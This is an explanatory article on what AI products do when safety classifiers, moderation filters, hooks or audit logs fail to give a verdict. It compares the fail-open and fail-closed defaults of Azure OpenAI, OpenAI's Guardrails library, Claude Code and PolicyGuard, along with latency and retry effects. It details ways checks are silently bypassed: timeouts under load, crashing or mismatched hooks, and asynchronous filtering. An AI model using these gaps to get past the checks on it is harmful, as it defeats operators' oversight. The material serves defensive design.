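# Fail-open and fail-closed behavior when AI safety classifiers, moderation services and audit logs fail

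## What can go wrong with a safety check, and what do fail-open and fail-closed mean?

The operator of a publicly available AI assistant usually surrounds the language model with other programs that inspect what users type, what the model writes and what it proposes to do, and that can stop any of these. Each of these automatic tests is a safety check. Most are safety classifiers, which are models that label text, images or actions as allowed or disallowed. Others are plain rules, such as a list of forbidden web addresses. Vendors tend to call all of them guardrails.

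Safety checks often run as separate services, and they can fail like other software. When a check fails, the assistant's code can either let the unchecked request proceed, which is called failing open, or block it, which is called failing closed. cdot65's *Fail Modes Guide*, written for a plugin that sends an assistant's messages to a security scanner, describes failing closed as high security with lower availability, and failing open as lower security with high availability. To choose between them, an operator also needs to know how the failures arise, how often they happen, and whether somebody caused them.

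### One request, from the user's message to the log

Take a shop's assistant, and a customer who asks it to refund an order to a new card.

The message goes to an input check, which may look for attempts to talk the model out of its rules (jailbreaks), instructions hidden in pasted text (prompt injection) or personal data. In OpenAI's Guardrails library, "preflight" checks run before the model call and "input" checks run in parallel with it, according to OpenAI's *Quickstart*. Running in parallel saves time, but the model may already have finished its reply when the input check times out.

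An output check is meant to read the model's reply before the customer does, but an assistant that streams its answer word by word may have shown half of it by the time the check breaks. *Output guardrails* (2024) describes a simple output check for GOV.UK Chat, a British government chatbot. After the model had generated an answer, one further call to OpenAI's GPT-4o tested it for every problem at once. The chatbot's team considered a separate call for each problem, but that would have used up more of its rate limits and added delay.

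In the refund case, the model proposes a call to the shop's payment tool, with an order number, an amount and a card. A tool check inspects the call before the tool runs. An unchecked refund is harder to reverse than an unchecked text reply. TrueFoundry, which makes a gateway for AI traffic, also lets developers check the tool's output. The design in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of how agents fail, applies simple rules to the agent's plan, the proposed call and its arguments. The rules return pass, block or corrective feedback, which lets the agent try again. If the agent runs out of retries, the software blocks the call permanently and sends a human an alert with the full history.

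An audit log runs alongside these checks and records requests, outputs and actions so that people can examine them later. *Countermind* (Schwarz, 2025) proposes an architecture, not yet built, in which a central component monitors every interaction and writes it to an append-only log that reveals tampering. A log is not a safety check, because it does not allow or block anything, but it can also fail, for example because of a full disk, a rejected password or an unreachable server. The assistant must then either continue without a record or stop.

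### How a check fails to answer

The same handful of faults can strike the input check, the output check and the tool check, and they are mundane.

- The check takes too long. The calling software waits for a fixed time, a slice of the latency budget (the time a service allows itself for a whole response), and then gives up. Heavy traffic makes this likelier. tianpan.co's *Your Guardrail Is a Model Too* (2026), a practitioner's essay, describes classifiers with a fraction of the main model's capacity, which therefore saturate first in a spike.
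- The check crashes, because it has run out of memory or because an engineer has deployed a broken version.
- The provider refuses the call, because the operator has hit a rate limit or used up a quota. Several checks that share one account can go down together. Engineers call this a common-cause failure: one fault that disables several safeguards at once.
- The network drops the connection, or the service rejects an expired key.
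- The check responds and the software cannot read the response. Many checks are themselves language models with instructions to reply in a structured format such as JSON, and a stray sentence of explanation can be enough to break the parsing. Penserai, whose gateway uses language models as evaluators, lists JSON parse errors beside timeouts, HTTP failures and rate limits.
- Somebody has configured the check wrongly. OpenAI's own example is an invalid model name.

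Bad configuration deserves particular concern because a wrong model name makes the check fail on every request until someone notices, whereas a timeout usually affects only a minority of requests. Testing at startup catches only some of these mistakes. The code in OpenAI's *Runtime*, the reference page for the part of the library that runs the checks, raises an error at loading if a setting has the wrong form. A correctly formed name that matches no model can pass that test and cause a failure later, when the system is in use.

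What happens in a failure also depends on whose code handles it. Mistral AI's *Moderation & Guardrailing* describes two ways for developers to add moderation. They can call a moderation endpoint, a safety classifier that software reaches over the network, which returns raw scores. Or they can include the moderation rules in the request to the model, with no separate call. Developers who call the endpoint have to write the error handling themselves, while those who include the rules in the request have less to write but depend on the provider's error handling and have to find out what it does.

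### Three outcomes, and code with room for two

A safety check can return a verdict of allow or block, or it can fail to return a verdict. When there is no verdict, a fail-open system lets the request or action through, and a fail-closed system blocks it. Requests and actions that go through without a verdict are unscreened traffic.

Access control, the part of computer security that governs who may open which file, has long had formal terms for this. In XACML 3.0, a standard from the industry body OASIS, a decision point evaluates the rules and an enforcement point acts on the result. The decision point can return Permit, Deny, Indeterminate or NotApplicable. Indeterminate covers errors such as a missing attribute, a network failure or a division by zero, and NotApplicable means no policy covers the request. A "deny-biased" enforcement point fails closed, granting access only on Permit,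 while a "permit-biased" one fails open, refusing access only on Deny. The standard also describes a base type of enforcement point, whose behavior on Indeterminate is "undefined".

Undefined behavior still turns into some behavior once the program runs. For AI guardrails, tianpan.co describes the choice between failing open and failing closed as one that someone made by accident. The accident can be as small as this:

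```
def is_blocked(text):
    try:
        verdict = classifier.check(text)
        return verdict == "disallowed"
    except Exception:
        write_to_log("classifier error")
        return False
reply = REFUSAL if is_blocked(message) else model(message)
```

The line `except Exception` catches every error, probably because the programmer wanted to keep the assistant from crashing. The function still has to return something, so it returns `False`, which means "not blocked", and the service fails open. If it returned `True` instead, the service would fail closed. Without an error handler, the error would stop the program before the model ran, so the request would also fail closed, but the user would see an error page instead of a refusal.

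The comparison with `"disallowed"` can also let a message through without raising an error. If the classifier returns an empty string or `"Disallowed"` with a capital letter, the comparison is false, so the message passes and nothing is logged. Testing for `verdict != "allowed"` would have blocked the message in both cases.

OpenAI's library behaves similarly, by design. Each check result has a true-or-false field for whether the check tripped and an optional field for whether it failed to run. When a check raises an error, the library by default records that it did not trip and that it failed to run. OpenAI documents that the default is to "treat guardrail execution errors as safe". An application that reads only the main field therefore cannot distinguish a clean message from an unexamined one. The library's counterpart to NotApplicable is an empty list of results, which the function returns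 if no check matches the type of content. An empty list contains no block, so an image that meets only text checks would pass without any error.

Security engineers class failing open as a defect. MITRE's *CWE-636*, an entry in a public catalog of software weaknesses, covers any product designed to respond to an error by falling back to a less secure state than other available options. MITRE traces the weakness to a wish to "fail functional" and so save on administration and support, and warns that it can give administrators a false sense of security. The 2025 OWASP Top Ten, a list of the main risks to web applications, includes the entry in its category for mishandling exceptional conditions. The definition is slightly too simple for AI assistants, because it ranks states by security alone. If a medical helpline's assistant stops responding because its profanity filter crashed, that is not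 obviously better than answering without the filter.

Operators also have options between failing open and failing closed. Under the OASIS standard, even a deny-biased enforcement point may resubmit a request or consult another decision point before denying it. A service can also fail stale, meaning it keeps running on the last configuration or data known to be good. Or it can switch to a degraded mode, a planned way of running with fewer functions while a check is unavailable. For example, the shop's assistant might keep answering questions about delivery times but hold all refunds.

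### A wrong answer is a different problem

Safety classifiers make many mistakes even when they are working normally. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a paper on safety controls for agents that use tools, reports a test of Llama-Guard-3-8B, a widely known classifier from Meta. The classifier flagged 85% of a curated set of violations and wrongly blocked 9% of harmless cases. It flagged only 54% of prompt injections from AgentDojo, a test suite for agents, and wrongly blocked 10% of harmless cases there.

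The classifier was working normally in those tests when it returned "safe" for 15% of the curated violations, and the surrounding software could not distinguish those verdicts from correct ones. Better training may reduce such errors, but error-handling rules don't apply to them. A missing verdict usually produces an exception or an expired timer when it happens, so an operator can have a rule for it. The distinction between a wrong verdict and a missing one is sometimes less clear. A classifier that passes everything because of a badly chosen threshold is still returning verdicts, even though they are bad ones. A language model that rambles when asked for a label has returned no verdict, even if careless parsing turns its output into an "allow".

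While a check is down, a service that fails open misses every violation, and a service that fails closed blocks every harmless request. Suppose the classifier is down for 1% of requests, at random. With the curated figures, failing open raises the share of missed violations from 15% to about 15.9%, and failing closed raises the share of harmless requests blocked from 9% to about 9.9%. These increases are small compared with the classifier's ordinary errors, but that conclusion depends on the failures being random. An outage removes the check for everyone at once, and an attacker who can cause one also chooses what to send during it.

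### Words that point both ways

"Open" and "closed" refer to a gate: an open gate lets requests through. (Electricians use the words the other way round, since an open circuit carries no current.)

"Fail-safe" is more ambiguous than "fail-open" or "fail-closed". In engineering it means failing into the state that does least harm, which depends on the equipment. The electric lock on a fire exit should release when the power fails, but the lock on a vault should hold. Shirey (2007), in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*, gives two definitions. The first makes fail-safe a synonym for fail-secure, which means keeping the system secure even if something gets damaged. The second is preventing damage to data, property and life, even if security suffers. Shirey calls these "opposing design alternatives" and advises against using the word in Internet documents without defining it. The US standards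 agency NIST adopted only the second definition for its own glossary, which contrasts *fail safe* with *fail secure*.

OpenAI's Guardrails library uses "fail-safe" differently again. Its default "Fail-Safe Mode" continues when a check cannot run, while its "Fail-Secure Mode" raises an exception. Mend, which publishes a similar library, uses the same names. OpenAI's fail-safe setting is therefore roughly what MITRE calls "fail functional" and contrasts with "failing safe".

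| Term | Who uses it this way | A request whose check gave no verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe | OpenAI, Mend | proceeds |
| Fail-safe | MITRE; Shirey, as a synonym for fail-secure | stops |
| Fail-safe | NIST; Shirey, in the damage-preventing sense | proceeds or stops, whichever prevents damage |
| Fail-secure | Shirey, NIST, OpenAI, Mend | stops |
| Fail functional | MITRE | proceeds |
| Permit-biased | OASIS | proceeds |
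| Deny-biased | OASIS | stops |

The terms fail-open and fail-closed are also applied to a model's own refusals. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) call the refusals of current models fail-open, because suppressing a single internal feature, as many jailbreak prompts do, is often enough to make a model comply with harmful requests. They train models to develop several independent refusal mechanisms, so that the others still work when an attack suppresses one. This method addresses attacks on a running model. If an outside classifier stops responding, the operator still has to decide what happens to the request, however robust the model's refusals are.

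## What do AI products do when a safety check gives no answer?

Few operators write all of this error handling themselves. They rent a filter from a cloud provider, install a library or use a finished agent, and the maker has usually chosen what happens when the check fails. Makers have chosen both to fail open and to fail closed, sometimes within one product.

### Azure OpenAI sends the reply unfiltered

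Azure OpenAI is Microsoft's cloud service for running OpenAI's models. Classifiers read both the user's prompt and the model's reply, and rate each on a four-level severity scale for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. If a rating for the prompt exceeds the customer's threshold, the call fails with HTTP status 400 (bad request). If a rating for the reply exceeds it, the call succeeds with status 200, but the `finish_reason` field is `content_filter` instead of the usual `stop`.

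When the filter is down or takes too long, the call also succeeds. According to the April 2026 version of Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, the request then "still completes without content filtering". In the example there, the status is 200, `finish_reason` has an ordinary value and the text is all there. The only sign of trouble is an object inside the response:

```
"content_filter_results": {
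  "error": {
    "code": "content_filter_error",
    "message": "The contents are not filtered"
  }
}
```

Microsoft advises developers to check for this error but describes no setting that would make the call fail instead. A developer who wants to fail closed has to make the application discard any reply that carries the error. That is easy when the reply arrives all at once, but with streaming the user may already have read part of it.

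The rule is at least two years old. The October 2024 version of Microsoft's *Content filtering* includes it in nearly the same words, and Microsoft repeated it in November 2025 for Foundry Models, a wider catalog of models on its AI platform. The 2024 and 2025 examples put the error under `content_filter_result`, but the 2026 example uses the plural, `content_filter_results`. Software that checks only one of those names could miss the error and treat an unfiltered reply as clean.

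Customers who want to switch the filter off on purpose must apply on a form and get Microsoft's approval, but in an outage they get unfiltered replies whether or not they have approval. A reasonable defense is that an outage is temporary, unlike a setting, and that for many applications an unfiltered answer is better than none. The strength of this defense depends on how often the filter fails, and the overview gives no figure for that.

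The position for agents is less clear. Microsoft now includes these filters in the guardrails of Microsoft Foundry, its platform for building AI applications. In its June 2026 overview of those guardrails, Microsoft describes a preview version for agents that can also scan an agent's tool calls and the data they return. A control that detects a risk can either annotate it or annotate and block it, but only the second option is available for agents. The overview doesn't cover what happens when a control cannot run. The agent guardrails use classifiers from the same Microsoft service, so the old rule may still apply. A shop whose agent issues refunds should test what happens when a control fails before relying on the guardrails.

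### OpenAI's library has a switch

OpenAI's Guardrails library fails open by default, but developers can change this more easily because the library runs inside their own program. Setting `raise_guardrail_errors=True` turns on Fail-Secure Mode, in which a broken check raises an exception.

The switch covers only checks that fail to run, and actual violations have their own settings. If an agent proposes a tool call that breaks a rule, the library by default blocks the call and lets the agent continue and explain the problem to the user. Setting `block_on_tool_violations=True` halts the whole run instead. A developer could easily turn this setting on, see the agent stop at a forbidden call in testing, and assume that it would also stop when a check fails to run.

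The developer also has to handle the exception. The sample program in OpenAI's quickstart catches only the exception for a tripped check, so in strict mode a broken check would stop the program with an error. Developers will then want to add a handler, but if it catches every error and carries on, the service will fail open again, even with Fail-Secure Mode switched on.

### Claude Code denies what its classifier has not reviewed

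Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, reads and edits files and runs shell commands on the user's computer. A classifier provided by Anthropic and scripts written by users can both check a proposed command before it runs. Claude Code handles failures of the classifier and failures of the scripts in opposite ways.

The classifier is part of auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions so that the user does not have to approve each one. Most interactive sessions in recent versions start in this mode. Claude Code first applies the user's rules, then allows reads and most edits in the project folder. It sends most of the remaining actions, mainly shell commands and network operations, to the classifier.

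In many sessions, Anthropic's server now reviews actions as part of the request to the main model. If the server returns no verdict on an action, Anthropic says Claude Code "denies the action rather than run it unreviewed". This can happen if the server's check times out, the response ends before the review results arrive, or a company's proxy rewrites the results into a form Claude Code cannot read. Claude Code can also deny an action if a user's script altered it after the server's review, because the verdict was for the original command.

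If the server does not review the session, Claude Code sends its own requests to a classifier and follows the same policy. It does not run the action if the check hits a rate limit, an overload, a timeout or a lost connection, or returns an answer that can't be parsed. According to Anthropic, the user then sees a dim line under the tool call reading "Not run · auto mode's check had no usable answer", and the full message often names the cause. A conversation too long for the classifier can instead lead to an ordinary permission prompt.

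In at least some cases, Claude Code tries to distinguish these denials from real blocks. Sometimes a separate safety filter refuses the classifier's own request because of something earlier in the conversation. The agent then receives a message that the denial is not a judgment on the action and that it should continue with other work. Before version 2.1.225, the agent received the same rejection as for an action the classifier had found unsafe.

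Because Claude Code fails closed, ordinary faults have caused trouble for its users. Before version 2.1.216, an expired login token made every classifier request fail, and Claude Code denied every action that needed review until somebody refreshed the token. It now refreshes the token and retries once. On Amazon's Bedrock cloud service, a customer whose account has no access to the classifier model still gets a denial on every attempt. This is a nuisance, but the customer learns about the bad configuration at once. Since version 2.1.280, Claude Code stops the turn when the server gives no verdict for ten responses in a row.

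Auto mode has one documented exception. An agent can hand part of a task to a subagent, a helper with its own conversation, and the classifier reviews the subagent's work and final report before the main agent reads the report. If the classifier is unavailable for that last review, Claude Code delivers the report anyway, with a note to verify the work before acting on it. This is less risky than running an unreviewed command, because the subagent's actions have already gone through the same rules as the main agent's, and the main agent's next actions will too.

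### Its hooks usually let the action go ahead

Claude Code runs user-written checks, called hooks, at set points, such as before every shell command. A hook can be a shell command, a web service, a tool, a subagent or a prompt to a model. Companies use hooks to enforce policy, such as a ban on deleting certain files.

A shell-command hook in Claude Code reports its result mainly through its exit code, the number a program returns when it ends. Zero means no objection, and 2 means block. Any other number normally counts as an error, and the action goes ahead. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* warns about this because the usual Unix code for failure is 1. A Python script that crashes also exits with 1, so if a company's Python policy script crashes while checking a command, Claude Code treats the crash as a hook error and does not block the command.

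The same happens when the script is missing or its path has a typo, and the check then fails on every command. Claude Code shows an error notice in the transcript, and Anthropic advises users to watch for it the first time they run a policy hook. The default time limit for a shell-command hook before a tool call is 600 seconds, so a hook that hangs can delay a command for ten minutes and then fail to stop it.

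When a hook fails, the command still passes through the rest of the permission system, so a user's rules, a prompt or the auto mode classifier may stop it. In `bypassPermissions` mode, which turns off prompts and safety checks for nearly all actions, there is very little else to stop it.

Since version 2.1.295 of Claude Code, users can add `"onFailure": "block"` to a hook. Claude Code then blocks the action if the hook cannot start, times out, ends with an unexpected exit code, returns output in the wrong format or, if it is a web service, returns an HTTP error. To test the setting, Anthropic suggests pointing the hook to a script that does not exist and asking the agent to run `ls`, a harmless command that lists files. Claude Code blocks the command if the setting is present and runs it otherwise.

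The setting applies only to shell-command and web-service hooks, not to hooks that call a tool or a model. If the tool a hook calls returns an error, or its server is not connected, the action continues. Plain text from a shell-command hook doesn't count as a failure either, so a script that prints the word "deny" and exits with 0 does not block the action, whatever the user has set. The setting also has no effect on hooks that run when the agent is about to finish. Blocking at that point sends the agent back to work, and the agent can't repair a hook that won't run.

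Some hooks fail closed without the setting. A hook that guards a change of model blocks the change if it times out, and a callback hook in Anthropic's kit for building agents blocks the tool call. On Windows, a failed policy hook can also block the tool call by default if Git Bash, a Unix-style command shell, is absent. Anthropic warns that a hook written for Windows PowerShell stops doing this once the user installs Git for Windows, which includes Git Bash, so the installation can turn a fail-closed check into a fail-open one.

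### A check that never starts raises no error

None of these settings helps if the software determines that a check does not apply. The OASIS standard calls this result NotApplicable, and it is easy to produce by accident.

A Claude Code hook has a matcher, a pattern that selects the tools it covers. The pattern `mcp__memory__.*` covers every tool from a server named "memory", but the shorter `mcp__memory` matches none of them. A hook with the shorter pattern never runs, so it never fails and never triggers `onFailure`. Skills, which are packages of instructions that can include their own hooks, have a similar problem. Since version 2.1.304, a skill that exceeds a limit on the number or size of hooks runs without any of its hooks, and users have to search the debug log to find out which skill it was.

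Foundry can also leave traffic unscreened while working as documented. Controls for some risks are not yet available for agents. A developer can still add such a control to a guardrail and attach the guardrail to an agent, but Microsoft notes that the control will not take effect. An agent's guardrail also completely replaces the underlying model's guardrail. If the model's guardrail scans for violent content but the agent's guardrail has no such control for tool calls, the tool calls are not scanned for violence.

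### PolicyGuard blocks on every error

*PolicyGuard* (Park, Kim and Shim, 2026) describes a research system that fails closed throughout. The system checks what a programmer types for passwords, personal data and confidential business information before the text reaches a coding agent. Its classifier is a language model that follows a policy written in plain English and returns allow, block or review.

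PolicyGuard blocks the prompt if the classifier times out (after 10 seconds by default), the call fails, the response is not valid JSON, or the software does not recognize the decision. Park and colleagues justify this by arguing that a missed secret exposes data irreversibly, while a false alarm "merely inconveniences the developer". This reasoning is sound for a single prompt but weaker in an outage, because every developer in the company loses the agent at once.

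The share of harmless prompts that PolicyGuard blocks depends heavily on what counts as an error. In its test, the main classifier, a 20-billion-parameter model, processed 927 synthetic prompts. The system blocked 96.5% of those with sensitive content and wrongly blocked 3.0% of the harmless ones. But only 834 of the 927 responses were valid JSON. Under its stated rule, PolicyGuard should have blocked the other 93 prompts, about one in ten, whatever they contained. Instead, a more forgiving parser extracted the decisions from those responses. If the malformed responses were spread evenly across the prompts, strict blocking would have raised the share of harmless prompts blocked from 3% to about 13%.

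A different model would avoid most of that. Ministral 8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 returned valid JSON every time in the same test, though they stopped less of the sensitive content (89.7% and 86.4%, respectively). If a product fails closed on unreadable answers, its classifier's formatting matters as well as its accuracy. Park and colleagues do not report how often calls timed out or failed, but 95% of responses came within 2.4 seconds, so the 10-second limit probably mattered little in the test.

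### The defaults side by side

| Check | Failure covered | Default | Can the user change it? | What the caller learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure OpenAI content filter | Filter down or too slow | Open | No setting described; the application can discard the reply | HTTP 200 with an error object inside |
| Foundry guardrails for agents (preview) | None stated in the overview | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
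| OpenAI Guardrails library | Check cannot run, e.g. invalid model name | Open | Yes, `raise_guardrail_errors=True` | "Not tripped", with the failure in a separate field; an exception in strict mode |
| Claude Code auto mode, actions | Timeout, failed call, unreadable verdict | Closed | The user can leave auto mode and approve the action | A "Not run" line, often with a cause |
| Claude Code auto mode, subagent's final report | Classifier unavailable | Open | Not stated | A note to verify the work |
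| Claude Code hooks, shell command or web service | Cannot start, crash, timeout, bad output | Open on most events | Yes, `onFailure: "block"` | An error notice |
| Claude Code hooks, tool call | Tool error, server not connected | Open | No `onFailure` field | A non-blocking error |
| PolicyGuard | Timeout, failed call, bad JSON, unknown decision | Closed | Only the time limit | The prompt does not go through |

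Failing open is the more common default in this small group, and the makers that chose it mostly supply general-purpose parts. Microsoft cannot know whether a customer is filtering a children's tutor or an internal search tool. Hooks are even more general. Many only format code or send notifications, and few users would want a crashed formatter to stop their work. Auto mode and PolicyGuard, whose checks each have one known purpose, are designed to fail closed. Auto mode's classifier also stands in for a person's approval, so an action that ran without a verdict would run without any approval.

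PolicyGuard's argument from irreversible harm fits only some of the rows. Azure OpenAI fails open, even though a user can't unread a dangerous answer from an unfiltered model. Habit may also explain part of the pattern, since hooks were in use before `onFailure` existed and changing the default would have broken working setups.

These are documented defaults, which are weak evidence of what services do in practice. A bank using Azure OpenAI may discard every unfiltered reply, and a start-up may have copied OpenAI's sample code without reading about strict mode. A company running a version of Claude Code older than 2.1.295 has no `onFailure` setting to turn on. Three companies and a research prototype are also not a fair sample of the market, since Amazon, Google, Cloudflare and NVIDIA all offer guardrail products.

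## Why do response-time limits push services toward failing open?

A working safety check can still fail by responding too slowly. When that happens, Azure's filter lets the reply through, while Claude Code's auto mode denies the action. Whoever sets the time limit usually considers how long users will tolerate waiting.

A safety check uses part of a service's latency budget, the time it has to respond. In an example from tianpan.co, a product promises the first word of a reply within two seconds. Its safety check has a p99 of 400 milliseconds (ms), meaning that 99% of checks finish within that time, which leaves the model 1.6 seconds. Some checks have much less time. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that Uber runs on its customer-facing agents, once on each request and once on each reply. Uber allows each call a fixed fraction of the application's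 response time, which works out at under 100 ms for 90% of calls.

If a safety check's verdict is late, a service that waits for it misses its response-time target, and refusing the request annoys a customer who has probably done nothing wrong. Letting the request through avoids both problems, and usually nobody notices.

### The time limit sets the unscreened share

Amazon's engineers often set a timeout by choosing an acceptable rate of false timeouts, such as 0.1%, and then looking up the matching percentile of the service's response times, in this case p99.9, according to the Amazon Builders' Library's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*. When a safety check fails open, this choice affects safety as well as reliability, because every request whose check takes longer than the timeout goes unscreened.

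If a service handles 10 million requests a day, fails open on timeouts, and sets its time limit at the check's p99 latency, 1% of requests, or 100,000 a day, go unscreened. With the limit at p99.9, 10,000 a day go unscreened.

Running several checks on each request makes it more likely that at least one will be late. Suppose five checks run in parallel, each with an independent 1% chance of being late. The probability that all five finish in time is 0.99⁵, or about 95.1%, so about 4.9% of requests (490,000 a day) miss at least one check. To get back to 1%, the operator would have to set each check's time limit at roughly the 99.8th percentile of its response times.

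Checks probably don't time out independently, because a long prompt slows every check that reads it. If the same requests are slow for every check, fewer requests miss a check than if timeouts were independent, but the ones that do will miss several at once. Long documents are also overrepresented among the unscreened requests, and they have the most room for hidden instructions.

Uber limits its classifier's input to 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words) and rejects longer prompts before the classifier runs. In a sample of 23,738 production prompts, 2.1% were too long. If a service with the same limit let such prompts through, it would leave more traffic unscreened than if it let through only the roughly 1% of requests that exceed a timeout set at the 99th percentile of response times.

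### How fast are safety classifiers?

On good hardware, many safety classifiers are fast enough for a chat product. *Protect* (2025) timed three of them on an Nvidia H100, a data-center chip, and each had a median below 30 ms. *Semalith v1.4* (2026) measured 11.6 ms for its own very small classifier and 387 ms for the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 on a consumer graphics card. But *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) puts Llama Guard 3 and similar models at 50 to 90 ms on an older card. Because reported times for the same model differ this much, an operator can't copy a time limit from a paper and has to measure the check in its own setup.

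In the Semalith test, the software cut prompts off at 256 tokens, so an operator who kept that setting would get a quick verdict on only part of a longer prompt.

Classifiers that write out their reasoning before answering are much slower. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports 664 ms per prompt with reasoning and 67 ms without. The classifier in *Protect* avoids this delay by writing its label before its explanation, so the calling software can act on the label at once. For text, the median time was 65 ms to the label and 653 ms to the end of the explanation.

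The slowest requests can take much longer than the median. *Reflex-Guard* (2026), a lightweight classifier on an older Nvidia T4, had a median latency of 41 ms and a p99 of 326 ms. The test used only 100 prompts, so the p99 depends on one or two of them.

| Classifier | Source | Hardware | Input | Typical time | p99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, 5 to 50 requests a second | Pal and colleagues | one accelerator | up to 4,096 tokens | 19–25 ms | 77–104 ms |
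| Protect | *Protect* | H100 | 1,024 texts | 26 ms | 70 ms |
| WildGuard | *Protect* | H100 | 1,024 texts | 22 ms | 51 ms |
| Llama Guard 4 | *Protect* | H100 | 1,024 texts | 28 ms | 61 ms |
| Reflex-Guard | *Reflex-Guard* | T4 | 100 prompts | 41 ms | 326 ms |
| Semalith | *Semalith v1.4* | RTX 4090 | up to 256 tokens | 12 ms | – |
| Llama Guard 3 | *Semalith v1.4* | RTX 4090 | up to 256 tokens | 387 ms | – |
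| Reasoning classifier | *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* | H100 | 500 prompts | 664 ms (mean) | – |

Most of these figures exclude network delay. Uber also tried models from OpenAI and Anthropic over their public APIs, but the models could not consistently meet the 100 ms target.

### Under load, ordinary requests time out too

The 1% figure holds only at the load under which the check's p99 was measured. As traffic grows, requests wait in a queue, and that wait counts toward the time limit.

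The simplest textbook model of a queue has one server, random arrivals and random processing times. Suppose a check needs 20 ms of processing on average, and the operator sets the limit at 184 ms, the 99th-percentile response time when the server is busy half the time.

| Share of time the server is busy | Average response time | Requests past the 184 ms limit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 ms | 1% |
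| 80% | 100 ms | 16% |
| 90% | 200 ms | 40% |
| 95% | 400 ms | 63% |

Delays grow quickly once requests exceed the classifier's capacity. If 120 requests arrive each second and the classifier can process 100, then after one second 20 are waiting, and a new request waits about 200 ms. From then on every request times out. Unless the server drops requests whose callers have given up, it uses all its capacity to produce verdicts that arrive too late.

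Real servers reduce this problem by processing several prompts together, but batching also adds delay. In the Semalith test, Llama Guard 3 handled 2.6 prompts a second one at a time and 4.3 a second in batches of eight, but each batch took 1.8 seconds. Uber's check avoided the problem because it had spare capacity. Its p99 latency passed 100 ms at 30 requests a second and was only 104 ms at 50, with the accelerator less than 65% busy throughout.

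When a check's response times are very consistent, a small slowdown can make many requests late. The text labels in *Protect* had a median latency of 65 ms and a p99 of 77 ms. With a limit of 77 ms, a fault that slowed every request by 12 ms would make about half of them late. The Amazon Builders' Library recommends adding some padding to the limit in such cases. It also describes an Amazon system with a limit of about 20 ms that timed out on a few requests after every deployment, because the timer included setting up a new secure connection. A fail-open safety check with the same problem would let those requests through unchecked.

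### What the user sees before the verdict

An operator can also save time by changing when the checks run. Suppose an assistant has three input checks that take 100, 200 and 400 ms, and a model that needs 800 ms to produce its first word and six seconds to finish.

If the checks run one after another before the model starts, their times add up and the first word appears after 1.5 seconds. If they run in parallel with each other, only the slowest one adds to the wait, and the first word appears after 1.2 seconds. In both cases the user sees nothing until every check has returned a result.

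The checks can also run alongside the model while the software holds back the answer. The first word then appears after 800 ms, because all three verdicts arrive before the model produces it. According to TrueFoundry's *AI Gateway Guardrails Overview*, the company's gateway does this with input checks and cancels the model's work if a check finds a violation. *HE-Guardrail* (2026), a study of classifiers for encrypted text, found no added delay from this arrangement, but the classifier occupied a second processor. The user still sees nothing unscreened, provided the software waits for late verdicts.

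TrueFoundry's gateway finishes its checks on each tool call before the tool starts, so every call adds a delay. An agent that makes 20 tool calls in a row, each with a 400 ms check, spends eight seconds waiting for checks to finish.

Checking the reply takes even longer if the software waits for all of it. In the example, the user would see an empty screen for more than six seconds. Most chat products stream their replies instead, so the software has to check text while the model is still writing. By default, Azure holds back a chunk of text, checks it, releases it and starts on the next. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes a similar default. The user sees only text that has passed, but may have read half an answer when a later chunk fails or the check stops responding. Small chunks appear sooner, but a violation can be split between two, so tianpan.co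 recommends giving the classifier some of the previous chunk as context.

Some newer systems check every token. *ADTGuard* (2026) adds about 2.3 ms per token for prompts of 128 to 2,048 tokens, or roughly 2.4 seconds over a reply of 1,024 tokens. In *Predict, Don't React* (2026), a one-billion-parameter classifier takes 3.7 ms per decision after 1,024 tokens of text, much less than the time an 8-billion-parameter model needs to write a token. The software can hold tokens briefly while the model keeps writing, so most of the delay comes at the start. If the classifier is slower than the model, text appears only as fast as the classifier can check it.

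The fastest option is asynchronous filtering, which shows the text first and checks it afterwards. *Content streaming* describes this option for Azure, where Microsoft promises a signal within about 1,000 characters of the offending text. In Microsoft's sample, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude", and the reply appears token by token until a filter for copyrighted text flags a stretch of nearly 1,000 characters. The stream then stops, and Microsoft advises developers to remove the text already on the screen.

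tianpan.co calls removing text that someone has already seen "theater". That seems too harsh for an insult, which is better withdrawn than left on the page, but it's fair for instructions on making a weapon. In effect, asynchronous filtering fails open for a moment on every reply, even when the filter is working.

When Microsoft (2023) announced the asynchronous filter, only approved customers could use it, because harmful text might appear before the filter's signal. The 2024 documentation kept that restriction, but the option is now open to all customers. Some developers use it just for speed. AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a help page for a programming toolkit, passes on a fix from users whose text arrived slowly and in big chunks: switching the filter from "Default" to "Asynchronous Filter". The page doesn't mention the effect on safety.

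TrueFoundry's gateway skips output checks altogether on streamed replies. An operator who had set those checks to block on any error could turn on streaming to make the assistant feel faster and disable the checks without seeing an error.

### Retries, circuit breakers and spare capacity

A service can retry a late check, since reading a message twice does no harm. If lateness is random and affects 1% of calls, one retry cuts the unscreened share to 0.01%, or 1,000 of 10 million requests. But both attempts have to fit within the time allowed for screening. A service that allows 400 ms might make two attempts of 200 ms, and the shorter limit makes each attempt more likely to fail. If the check is slow because the prompt is long, the second attempt will probably be late too.

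Retries add work to a service that is already overloaded. The Amazon Builders' Library describes a chain of five services that each try three times, which can multiply the load on the last one by 3⁵, or 243. An assistant whose app and gateway both make three attempts can send its classifier nine calls for one message. Engineers usually lengthen and randomize the pauses between attempts so that callers don't all retry at once, but a check that must finish within 100 ms has no time for pauses. AWS's *REL05-BP03 Control and limit retry calls* recommends capping retries or total time to avoid backlogs that keep a system overloaded after the original cause has gone.

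A circuit breaker is code that stops calling a failing service once errors pass a threshold. It saves users a pointless wait and gives the classifier time to clear its queue. But if 30% of checks are late and the breaker trips, a fail-open service goes from 30% unscreened to 100%, and a fail-closed one refuses every request. AWS's *REL05-BP05 Set client timeouts* recommends circuit breakers for failing fast, but the Amazon Builders' Library warns that they are hard to test and can slow recovery. It recommends limiting retries with a token bucket instead, which gives callers an allowance that refills at a fixed rate.

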